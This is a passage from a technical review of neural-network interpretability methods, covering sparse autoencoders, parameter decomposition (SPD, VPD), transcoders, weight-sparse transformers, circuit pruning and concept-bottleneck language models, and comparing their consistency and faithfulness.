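A strong enough assumption will make any method consistent. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives essentially the same answer every time, but few researchers would expect each direction to be a concept. Nelson and colleagues call consistency a "bare minimum" for SAEs. If two runs give conflicting accounts of a mechanism, at least one must be wrong, but both may be wrong even when they agree.

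As with absorption, the cause can be the objective that all the runs share. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives conditions that the best dictionary must meet under an L1 penalty. One is that no latent fires only when another latent is active. A network might well have a feature for text in the base64 encoding and a narrower one for ASCII characters written in base64. The best dictionary can't contain both, because the narrower one would fire only when the broader one does. Every well-trained SAE will therefore split or merge them, however the network represents them.

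Dorrell also found that as the dictionary grows, latents keep splitting until every direction in which an activation occurs has its own latent. In a wide enough dictionary, every local minimum of the loss is also a global one, so training could no longer get stuck in a worse solution because of its starting weights, but the dictionary would be little more than a list of the data.

The best dictionary also depends on which texts the researcher chose. Dorrell found that real SAEs met the conditions on the dataset they were trained on, but failed them more and more on datasets less similar to it, even though the network's weights stayed the same.

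Runs can also agree because they started with the same weights. Wang and colleagues trained pairs of ordered SAEs on two different datasets but gave each pair the same starting weights. The dictionaries had an average similarity of about 0.8, and the order of their latents matched almost perfectly. The researchers suspect this is because the later latents barely moved during training. If so, much of the agreement would come from the shared random starting weights.

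### Testing SAEs on features that researchers chose

Researchers also test SAEs on artificial activations built from features they chose. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tried to make such a test realistic. Their data contain 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features are much more common than others, some tend to occur together, and many occur only when a broader feature does, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". They gave their SAEs only 4,096 latents, because real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the model has features.

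Even the best SAEs had an average F1 of only about 0.88 when each latent was used as a detector for the true feature it matched best. Linear probes trained on labeled data averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most common features. A linear method could therefore detect these features reliably, but the SAEs, which were trained without labels, didn't learn to do it as well.

Matryoshka SAEs detected the true features best, even though their reconstructions were poor. Matching pursuit SAEs produced the best reconstructions, but their latents matched the true features badly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the features into fewer dimensions, which made the features overlap more, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance but found the features less well. They had learned to exploit accidental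 overlaps between features.

Something similar may have happened to Nelson and colleagues' five-step encoder, which had the lowest error on Pythia-160M and the least consistent codes. It did very well on their artificial data, but the features in those data had no hierarchy and the encoder had enough latents to represent them all, so there was less to gain from learning the wrong features.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that the bottleneck is in the SAEs and their training, not in the hypothesis that features are directions. Their experiment shows that SAEs fall short even when that hypothesis is true, but it can't show that the hypothesis is true of language models, where curved features could cause further errors. They also acknowledge that nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they overlap. They therefore recommend using the benchmark to find faults in new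 designs and then trying the promising ones on language models.

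## Using the network's weights to decide between decompositions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns only from activations, whatever assumptions researchers build into it. The network's weights provide further evidence, because they determine which differences between activations affect later layers. For example, the weights can show that a "formal French" latent merges two concepts, if later neurons respond to French and to formality but none responds specifically to the combination.

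### Features that don't form a dictionary

Lucius Bushnaq, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that there may be no correct dictionary of activations, even if every feature is a direction. In Bushnaq's example, a language model represents a thousand animals in 50 dimensions, which stand for attributes such as size and furriness. Each animal is a combination of these attributes. Some later circuits read the "elephant" direction to look up facts about elephants. Others read a single attribute, such as furriness to predict that an animal will bother someone with allergies.

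The problem appears even with two attributes. Suppose the first number in an activation represents size, the second represents furriness, and "bear" is (0.8, 0.6). When a text mentions a bear, a neuron that reads size gets 0.8, one that reads furriness gets 0.6, and one that reads the bear direction gets 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The network uses all three numbers. But if a dictionary includes all three vectors at these strengths, it counts the bear twice and reconstructs (1.6, 1.2). Halving the strengths fixes the reconstruction, but they no longer match what the neurons read.

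Bushnaq argues that treating only the attributes as real features, and "bear" as a mere combination like the "blue square" latent, makes the circuits for animals very hard to understand. A circuit that stores one fact about elephants would need fifty connections to attributes instead of one connection to "elephant". Describing everything in terms of animals has the opposite problem, since the allergy circuit would need a connection to every animal.

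The example is hypothetical, and Bushnaq only guesses that real models often work this way. But there is no obvious reason why different circuits would share one dictionary. Bushnaq therefore suggests first splitting the weights into simple circuits, then looking at which directions each circuit reads from and writes to.

### Splitting the weights into components

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced a method for this called attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). APD treats all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers and splits it into components, which are lists of the same length that should add up to the original. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input.

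For any given input, a network uses only part of what it has learned. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, removing that component should affect the output only when the network uses that fact.

APD measures simplicity by rank. A matrix of rank one has the form *uv*ᵀ and turns an activation *h* into (*v*·*h*)*u*, so it reads along one direction, *v*, and writes along another, *u*. A matrix of rank *r* is the sum of *r* such matrices. APD penalises components that have high rank or occupy many layers.

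For each batch of inputs, APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output. It then runs the network with only the highest-ranked components and adjusts them so that the output matches the original network's.

Braun and colleagues tested APD on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. One network uses a matrix *W* to compress five inputs into two numbers, and is trained to recover the inputs from those numbers. Few inputs are active at once, and each uses only its own column of *W*, so the five columns are the natural components. APD found the columns' directions almost perfectly, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998, but made them about 11% too short. Singular value decomposition, a standard way to split a matrix, could have found at most two components, because *W* has rank two.

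Another network computes 100 functions with only 50 neurons, so each neuron has to help compute several functions. APD found a component for each function, even in a version with the neurons spread over two layers. But some components also computed part of a second function. APD also required a lot of tuning, and each component took up as much memory as the original network.

### Learning importance through random ablation

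*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the gradient estimates with actual ablations. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which can outnumber the matrix's rows or columns. For every input, small auxiliary networks predict each subcomponent's importance *g*, a number from 0 to 1.

SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between *g* and 1. A subcomponent stays intact if its *g* is 1, but may shrink by any amount or disappear if its *g* is 0. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the predicted values of *g* so that the network's output changes little under these ablations. A penalty also pushes every *g* towards 0, so *g* should stay high only where the output depends on the subcomponent.

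Random ablation tests many combinations of subcomponents, which matters when they interact. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to an output and another subtracts 1. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that always removed all the "unimportant" subcomponents together could wrongly classify both as unimportant. SPD sometimes removes only one, which changes the output, so it has to classify both as important.

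SPD can also handle the earlier pair of neurons that share their incoming weights and cancel each other's output. Their outgoing weights form the rank-one matrix *u*(1, −1)ᵀ, which multiplies *u* by the difference between the two neurons' activations. That difference is always zero, so removing any share of the matrix has no effect, and SPD can give the matrix an importance of 0.

Backups are a harder case. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proves that two parts of a network can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when ablated alone, even though only one of them takes over when some other part is missing. Random ablation will sometimes remove both a main part and its backup, so SPD has to mark one of them as important. But if the backup fully compensates for the main part, SPD can mark either one.

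On the network with five inputs, SPD recovered the columns' directions, and their lengths to within 1%. On the network with 100 functions, SPD and APD gave different results. APD split the matrix from the neurons to the output into about 100 components, one per function. SPD split it into 50 subcomponents that were all active on every input, which Bushnaq and colleagues interpret as a single mechanism of rank 50.

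They consider SPD's answer more accurate, partly because it reproduces the network's computation more closely, but they weren't sure beforehand what the right answer was. When they set the penalty on importance too high, SPD also split the matrix into roughly one subcomponent per function, though it reconstructed the network less accurately. So even in a toy model, the answer can depend on how strongly the method favours using few parts.

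### Imitating a layer with a transcoder

A more common way to study a layer's computation is to train a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but predicts the layer's output from its input. Unlike an SAE, which describes activations the network has already computed, a transcoder replaces the computation, so it may produce the right outputs in a different way than the layer does.

Chris Olah of Anthropic demonstrated this in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (2025) with a simple layer that computes the absolute value of each input *x* as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). When the inputs varied independently, the transcoder learned these two functions for each input, as it should. Olah then made 5% of the training data copies of a single example, in which the first three inputs were 1 and the rest were 0.

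The transcoder now learned a latent that fired on this repeated example and produced the whole answer at once. This is the merging problem again, since one active latent is sparser than three. But the layer itself has no special mechanism for the example.

The difference matters when the input changes. Suppose the memorising latent computes ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ + *x*₃ − 2) and writes the result to the first three outputs. On the repeated example it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). If *x*₁ drops to 0.9, the real layer gives (0.9, 1, 1), but the latent gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

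Olah proposes also matching the layer's Jacobian, which measures how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For a ReLU layer, the Jacobian is the sum, over the active neurons, of each neuron's outgoing weights times its incoming weights. Reordering or rescaling the neurons doesn't change it, so it avoids some of the arbitrariness of the weights. Adding this requirement removed the memorising latent, although the latents for the first three inputs were still slightly off.

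Olah doesn't think transcoders should match the Jacobian perfectly. If a network spreads a feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, the Jacobian includes small side effects of those other features, which a good explanation should leave out.

### Decomposing a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended SPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, VPD, also searches for the most damaging ablations, because random sampling may miss them.

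They justify the stricter test with a decomposition that is clearly wrong. It has one component for each training text, which makes the network give the right output on that text, and one more component that makes them all sum to the original weights. Only one component is important for each text, but the decomposition is just a lookup table. Braun and colleagues had argued that requiring the components to sum to the original weights would prevent feature splitting, yet the lookup table meets that requirement. It fails only when some of the "unimportant" components stay in place and interfere with the output.

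VPD had 38,912 subcomponents available, used about 10,000, and marked an average of 205 as important for each token. The original model had a loss of 2.71. The loss rose to 2.84 with random ablations, and to between 2.94 and 3.02 with only the important subcomponents, depending on the cutoff. The original model had reached a loss of 3.02 after 8% of its training and 2.94 after 12%, so the decomposition leaves out much of what the model learned.

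The decomposition also isn't robust to a determined search for harmful ablations. After 20 steps of search, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original outputs was 0.83, and after 320 steps it was 40. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents are therefore very important. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition needs to survive every such attack, because an attack can exploit tiny interference effects that would rarely matter otherwise. However, they don't know how much robustness is enough.

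The results on feature splitting are better. When the number of available subcomponents increased eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of latents in use in the paper's transcoders grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

Many subcomponents also have recognisable roles. One pair in the second attention layer makes the model attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's contribution eliminated most of this attention in several heads. Researchers who treated each head as the basic unit could have mistaken this for several separate mechanisms.

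The researchers also edited the model to complete emoticons with a surprised face by changing what one subcomponent writes. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, even though the researchers had picked a task that seemed well suited to their method.

Transcoders in the same model showed the kind of mismatch Olah was worried about. The researchers trained some to preserve the model's final output while each received the original model's activations. Replacing all the MLPs with these transcoders raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when each still received the original activations, but by about 3 when each received activations already altered by the earlier ones. VPD's increase was between 0.32 and 0.42 in both cases. The best transcoders beat VPD under their training conditions, but they evidently hadn't learned a general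 replacement for each layer.

### What the weights leave open

If the weights determined a single decomposition, separate runs of VPD should find it. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD and several kinds of transcoder with different random seeds, then compared each vector with its closest match in another run. One kind was the cross-layer transcoder, whose latents can write to several layers.

| Method | Average cosine similarity between seeds |
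|---|---|
| Transcoders trained to match each layer's output | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to match each layer's output | 0.61 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents read | 0.52 |
| VPD, directions that subcomponents write | 0.48 |
| Transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the model's final output | 0.35 |
| VPD before training | 0.13 |

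VPD is much less consistent than ordinary transcoders, but slightly more consistent than transcoders that, like VPD, are trained on the final output. The training objective may therefore cause much of the inconsistency. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect there may be "an entire space of optimal parameter components" rather than a single correct answer.

Part of the freedom to choose between decompositions comes from using rank to measure how simple each part is. Suppose a layer writes along *u* when it reads French along *v*₁, and also when it reads formality along *v*₂. Each of these computations is a rank-one matrix, but their sum, *u*(*v*₁ + *v*₂)ᵀ, also has rank one, so a decomposition can merge them without increasing the rank of any part. The researchers saw signs of this merging in some VPD subcomponents, which seemed to take part in two unrelated computations.

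VPD discourages such mergers with a penalty proportional to *s*·log₂(1 + *s*) for a subcomponent that is fully important on *s* tokens. If French and formality each matter on 100 tokens, with no overlap, this formula gives a total of about 1,332 for two separate subcomponents and 1,530 for a merged one. But if the two concepts overlap on more than about a fifth of their tokens, the merged subcomponent has the lower penalty. The weights are the same in both cases, so whether French and formality count as one mechanism or two depends here on the choice of texts.

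Researchers also have to decide which subcomponents belong together. In one of SPD's toy tests, the network contained a two-dimensional identity matrix, which passes its input on unchanged. SPD correctly used only two of its 20 subcomponents. But subcomponents for any two directions at right angles, such as (1, 0) and (0, 1), can sum to the identity matrix, so researchers can identify only the pair as a whole.

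In language models, VPD can group subcomponents that tend to be important on the same tokens, but a setting called α determines how often they must coincide. For 10,000 equally common subcomponents, two qualify for merging under the researchers' formula if they coincide at least 13% of the time when α is 1, and at least 60% when α is 10. The researchers didn't tune α carefully and mostly studied subcomponents individually. Their grouping method also misses mechanisms whose parts act on different tokens, as the query and key parts of an attention mechanism often do.

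*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a method for finding directions in weight space that reconstruct the network's gradients on individual examples. It doesn't split the weights, and because its criterion is different, it isn't guaranteed to find the same mechanisms as methods that do.

Finally, all these methods explain one particular set of weights, although other weights could compute the same function. Some differences are harmless, such as rotating the whole residual stream, which just rotates the directions that subcomponents read and write. But Braun and colleagues point out that essentially the same computation may count as more complex when a network spreads it over several layers than when it fits in one. They would prefer a measure of simplicity that ignores how a network divides a computation between layers, but they don't have one yet.

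## Training networks under constraints that make them easier to interpret

The methods described so far don't change the trained network. Researchers can also restrict training so that the network has fewer possible ways to encode concepts, as Srinivas recommends. This may make the network worse at its task. The restriction may also fail in a way that is harder to notice, if training moves the tangled information to a part of the network that the restriction doesn't cover.

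### An activation function that favours single neurons

An early attempt at Anthropic ran into both problems. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the non-linear function in a transformer's MLPs with one that multiplies each neuron's value by its softmax share, which is much larger for high values than for low ones. The list (4, 0, 0, 0) comes out almost unchanged, but (1, 1, 1, 1) shrinks to a quarter of its size. A feature therefore loses most of its strength if it is spread over many neurons rather than held in one.

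With only this change, the models performed about as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller, and larger models lost more performance. Elhage and colleagues recovered the loss by adding a LayerNorm step after the new function. In blinded tests, a person could quickly find a clear explanation for 60% of neurons in the new models, compared with 35% in ordinary ones, although the gain was smaller in the largest models.

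However, the extra step, LayerNorm, may also let the network spread features across neurons again. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of numbers and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose a feature occupies two of four neurons, as (1, 1, 0, 0). The new function shrinks this to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), but LayerNorm turns both versions into (1, 1, −1, −1), so later layers receive the spread-out feature at full strength. The researchers think this let the models keep some features in superposition, as small activations that are easy to overlook. The change probably made some features clearer and others harder to find.

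Barez and colleagues conclude that constraining one step may not remove the incentive for superposition, which they see as a reason to constrain the whole network.

### Setting most weights to zero

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The share of weights they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also limited activations, keeping about a quarter of the values wherever they applied the limit.

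Many re-encodings require more nonzero weights, so limiting the number of nonzero weights discourages them. Suppose a neuron reads French from the first of two channels (entries) of the residual stream, with weights (1, 0). If we rotate the stream by 45 degrees, the neuron needs the weights (0.71, 0.71), so it uses two nonzero weights instead of one. An ordinary model can make this change freely because it has no limit on nonzero weights. In a weight-sparse model, spreading a concept over several channels uses up more of the limit wherever a layer reads or writes the concept. Training therefore favors keeping each concept in few channels, but it doesn't guarantee a unique encoding, because many different networks may fit within the same limit.

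Gao and colleagues tested whether the models had become easier to interpret by writing 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searching for the smallest circuit that could still do each task. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention channels, and the places where a layer reads or writes a residual channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights between those nodes.

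The search gives every node an on/off switch and trains the switches to keep both the task loss and the number of nodes left on low. A switch has no useful gradient, so the researchers substituted the gradient of a smooth curve. They fixed each removed node at its average activation over the training data. They usually aimed for a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

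Circuits in a sparse model were roughly 16 times smaller than in an ordinary ("dense") model with the same pretraining loss. When the researchers removed only the circuit from the model, performance on the task collapsed. Keeping fewer nonzero weights in a model of fixed size made the circuits smaller but the model worse. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and also improved the model.

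### Two circuits that people could read

One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first MLP, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always positive, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type, which determines the closing mark.

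This fully explains how the circuit does the task, but not everything its parts do. The circuit uses nine of the 41 edges that connect the two neurons and two attention channels to the rest of the network. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary code.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list. If this is right, the model should close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, because the average falls as the list gets longer. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens only 0.05. Gao and colleagues tested long nested lists, and the full, unpruned model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability.

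This is better evidence than the circuit's size, because the prediction concerned new inputs and could have been wrong. It meets the standard Geiger, Harding and Icard proposed for a good explanation. But the result covers only one simple behaviour. The researchers also spent about a day on each circuit they interpreted by hand. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still often spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

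### Whether pruning finds circuits that the model uses

A small circuit that does the task may not be the one the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, trained two-layer weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly confirmed that their circuits are smaller. Drori then ran the pruning method on a nonsense task, in which the circuit had to output "when" after a phrase with a female name, such as "when rita went to the woods," and "is" after one with a male name.

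Pruning left a circuit of about 30 nodes that followed a nonsense rule correctly more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing between "he" and "she", needed about 10 nodes. The model had no reason to learn the nonsense rule, so the pruning must have produced the behaviour by removing particular nodes. Sutter and colleagues' alignment maps had a similar problem, since they could supply an algorithm the network lacked.

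Some nodes also changed their role. One was active on female names in the pruned circuit but on male names in the full model.

In another test, Drori pruned the same model 100 times with different random seeds. The task was to predict the final pronoun in sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun matches the first name. In every sentence used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model didn't rely on this shortcut, as it was right 81% of the time on sentences where both people had the same gender. But many of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss did, and they got nearly all of these sentences wrong.

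Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their average because this gave smaller circuits, but now suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones. The results are evidence against the pruning method and provide little evidence about sparse training. They also don't undermine the bracket example, because the researchers checked their prediction on the unpruned model.

Normalisation is again part of the problem. Removing nodes shrinks the final activation, but the last normalisation step scales it back up, so a few nodes can appear to have the effect of many. When Drori fixed the scaling factors at their original values, pruning needed much larger circuits to reach the same loss. These larger circuits generalised better to same-gender sentences in one model but worse in another. A commenter who had seen similar problems with parameter decomposition suggested letting an adversary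 choose which of the discarded nodes to remove, much as VPD does.

### What individual weights do

If a network has few enough weights, researchers can try to explain them one at a time without choosing a task first. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from MLPs and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then described those places with short Python functions, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

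They tested each description by removing the weight everywhere except where the description applied. For example, if removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.0010, but keeping it where the description applies limits the increase to 0.0001, the description recovers 90% of the weight's effect. Keeping the weight only where the description does not apply should recover very little. A description passed if it recovered at least 75% of the effect, its opposite recovered at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of the text.

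The table gives the share of nonzero weights whose descriptions passed. The last column counts only weights whose descriptions held up reliably across ten new text samples.

| Model | Same text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The first column shows how easy it is to fit a plausible description to a weight in any model. Descriptions of the sparse models' weights hold up clearly better on new text. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable description. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects have one.

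Looking at weights can also correct an explanation based on neurons alone. One neuron in Gao and colleagues' model seemed to detect digits, but its nine nonzero input weights fell into groups, including some for one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that such a description covers when a weight matters, but not what it computes. Their functions also use only nearby tokens, so the method would miss a weight that depends on meaning. The choice of language model changed the pass rates by up to about 30 percentage points, though the ranking of the four models stayed the same.

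### The cost of sparse weights, and bridges to dense models

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because their scattered nonzero weights can't make good use of the chip units built for dense matrices. On Nvidia's H100, those units perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion.

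Gao and colleagues expect some improvement, but think weight-sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones or reach the frontier. They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao calls the inefficiency "terrible" and says that having to train a special model is a downside the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

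One way around this is to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside "bridges" that translate between its activations and those of an existing dense model before every attention and MLP step. They also trained the pair on mixed runs, in which one model starts the computation and the other finishes it. This should make the sparse model match the dense one at each layer, not just in its final output.

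They then changed one channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar edit, meant to make the model end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect.

These edits show that the bridges can find directions that control the dense model, but not that the dense model computes its answer in the same way. The researchers note that each bridge, which translates in both directions, can also be seen as a sparse autoencoder. It may therefore have the same trouble choosing between features. The researchers suggest training bridged models for narrow but important subjects such as deception, which would take far fewer resources than explaining a frontier model completely.

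### Adapting a model to a nearly orthogonal dictionary

Researchers can also choose a dictionary with good properties and then retrain the model to work with it. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) wanted to let researchers change one feature without disturbing others. Adding 10 units of one dictionary vector to an activation raises its dot product with another by 5 if the two vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, but by only 0.5 if their similarity is 0.05.

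They started with a TopK SAE with 65,536 latents and fine-tuned it with a penalty on the squared dot products between its dictionary vectors. They then froze the dictionary and inserted the SAE halfway through Gemma 2 2B, so everything the later layers received passed through it. Finally, they fine-tuned the SAE's encoder and small additions to the model's attention weights on maths problems. Restricted isometry also requires little overlap between vectors that are active together, but here the model is also trained to fit the dictionary.

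The vectors can't all be at right angles, because Gemma's residual stream has only 2,304 dimensions. A standard bound that Miller and colleagues cite implies that the squared similarities between a vector and all the others add up to at least 27 on average. A penalty can spread this overlap thinly over thousands of vectors, but can't remove it. The SAE then discards most of the overlap by keeping only 20 latents active. The paper's theorem about interference assumes a simpler model without this step.

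For the main test, the researchers found 12 latents that stood for male first names. In 30 maths problems, they replaced the latent for the original name with one for another name, which gave 3,960 combinations. The model used the new name in 74.9% of its answers with the strongest penalty, and in 62.2% without one. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, didn't change significantly.

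The strongest penalty reduced side effects only slightly. With it, the edited answer preserved 77.3% of the original's wording in order, compared with 76.3% without a penalty. With either of the two weaker penalties, the edited answer preserved less than it did with none. The task is also easy, since a person's name has no effect on the arithmetic. Swapping a latent that matters for the calculation would be a harder test, as Miller and colleagues acknowledge.

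They suggest that less overlap might also make the features easier to identify uniquely. Nelson and colleagues, however, found that their overlap penalty made SAE codes less consistent on Pythia-160M. The network in their experiment couldn't adapt to the dictionary, so the two results may not conflict.

### Smoothness

Srinivas favours training networks to be smooth, and the argument is clearest for gradients. The functions *x* and *x* + sin(2π*x*) agree at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3, so training data containing only whole numbers can't determine the slope. A preference for smooth functions selects *x*. Srinivas reports that training for smoothness makes a network's gradients more "perceptually aligned", meaning that they correspond better to what people see in an image.

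It's less clear how smoothness would settle the choice of features. Rotating an activation and compensating in the next layer leaves the network's function unchanged, so a penalty on that function would be the same for both versions. A penalty on each layer separately could discourage some curved codes, such as (*a*, *b* + *a*²), whose second number changes faster as *a* grows. But rotation preserves all distances, so a rotated code is as smooth as the original. Even at best, smoothness would leave the choice of axes open, and researchers would still have to find the features in some other way. Srinivas offers no experiment on features and regards the choice of constraint as an open question.

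### Concept bottlenecks

Labels can directly determine which axes a network uses to represent concepts. In a concept bottleneck model, the network first predicts a list of named concepts and then computes its answer from that list. For example, it might predict a bird's wing colour and beak shape, then use those to identify the species. Training combines a loss for the concepts with a loss for the answer. Koh and colleagues developed the approach in 2020 for images and tabular data. *From Found to Designed* (2026) notes that language-model researchers have only recently begun to build concepts into a model's core structure.

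*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest example here, Steerling-8B, from the company Guide Labs. The model has eight billion parameters and learned to fill in masked tokens. The team first extracted more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and trained an annotator to label over a trillion tokens of text with them. They then placed a concept module between the last transformer layer and the step that scores possible tokens. Because no list of concepts can cover everything in language, the module also has an unnamed channel for what the list leaves out.

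The module adds up the contributions of its parts, so researchers can split every token's score exactly into those contributions. If French contributes 2.0 to the score of the word "le", cooking contributes 0.5 and everything unnamed contributes 0.7, the score is 3.2. Researchers can steer the model by increasing or reducing one of these contributions.

The module is placed where the network already had the least freedom to re-encode concepts, because under Roeder and colleagues' conditions the outputs determine the last activation up to a linear map. The labels help to choose among the remaining encodings. The method doesn't constrain how any of the transformer layers before the module encode concepts, so it shows which concepts contributed to an output but not how the model computed them.

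### How information can leak around a bottleneck

A contribution labelled "French" may contain information about more than whether a text is French. Suppose a model should give every French text a score near 1, but gives formal ones 0.97 and informal ones 0.91. Both scores predict the label well, but the next layer can use the difference to tell whether the text is formal. Researchers call this leakage. The model could use its named concepts to pass on unnamed information, and a person who read only the labels would misunderstand what the output depends on.

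An unnamed channel reduces the need for this, but it might also carry information that the named concepts are meant to hold. If it carries the information that a text is French, for example, removing the French concept wouldn't stop the model from writing French. *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes adversarial training as one remedy. Typically, an adversary tries to recover the named concepts from the unnamed channel, and the model learns to prevent it. This protects only against the kinds of encoding that the adversary can detect.

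Some models instead keep the unnamed vectors at right angles to the named ones, but the two sets can still carry overlapping information. For example, if the vector for French points along (1, 0) and an unnamed vector points along (0, 1), both can still be active on exactly the same texts.

Madsen and colleagues report that larger Steerling models separate the named and unnamed parts more cleanly and route more of each prediction through the named concepts. This is encouraging, since we might expect the opposite from a model that relied increasingly on leakage. A more direct test would be to remove a concept from the named part and check whether the behaviour also disappears.

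The survey describes Codebook Features, a 2024 method that makes a model's activations discrete by replacing them with combinations of vectors from a learned list. Each vector is either selected or not, so small differences in strength can't carry hidden information. The method needs no labels, but its results come from fairly small models and few tasks.

### Whether constrained models can keep up

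Evidence from weight-sparse models suggests they can't reach frontier ability at a reasonable cost. Steerling's results are much better. Madsen and colleagues trained it on about 1.35 trillion tokens, and its average benchmark score is within roughly 10% of the scores of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing power.

Those models differ in many other ways, so the team's scaling experiments are more informative. They trained models with and without the concept module over a thousandfold range of computing power, for both ordinary next-token prediction and their own architecture. The module carried a small penalty that didn't grow with scale. At eight billion parameters, it makes up 4% of the model.

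This is good evidence that some interpretability constraints don't reduce performance more as models grow. But a frontier model uses far more computing power than any model in these experiments. The small loss in performance is also less surprising because the module constrains so little of the network. The pattern may not hold for other designs, since without the extra LayerNorm, larger models with softmax linear units lost more performance than smaller ones.

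Barez and colleagues describe work in which researchers fine-tuned a trained language model so that each attention head attends to only a few tokens, with performance close to the original. Kolmogorov–Arnold networks are a more radical redesign in which every connection has its own learned curve. Researchers can plot these curves and sometimes turn them into formulas, but training takes more computation, and nobody has convincingly scaled the design up to large language models.

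There is no general answer to how large a sacrifice interpretability requires. In these examples, the sacrifice seems to depend mostly on how much of the computation a constraint covers, and the constraints that require little sacrifice leave the network mostly free.

### Readable circuits may still differ between seeds

Almost all of these experiments measure whether people can read or control one trained model. Gao and colleagues mention different seeds only when comparing which tokens are hard to predict, and that comparison concerns the models' outputs. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim test descriptions on new text, and Miller and colleagues compare different penalties. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) steers a model with 1.3 billion parameters towards 100 concepts and scores the text for relevance and fluency. Models could do well on any of these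 tests even if every training run produced a different encoding.

Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, come closest to testing this. They trained transformers to predict the next step of simple proofs, using five levels of weight sparsity and three seeds for each. They mainly compared a dense model with one that had 75% of its weights set to zero. To measure the overlap between circuits, they listed the ten most important attention heads in each and divided the number of heads in both lists by the number in at least one.

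The overlap was 0.67, equivalent to the lists sharing about eight heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the selection rule broke ties by head order, which favoured the same positions in both models. With random tie-breaking, the overlap fell to 0.03. When Sheng and Fu compared groups of connections instead, the overlap was 0.16, about what they would expect by chance.

They also compared seeds, but with the same tie-breaking rule, so high overlap would mean little. Low overlap is also hard to interpret, because two separately trained models may have equivalent heads in a different order, which a comparison by position would miss.

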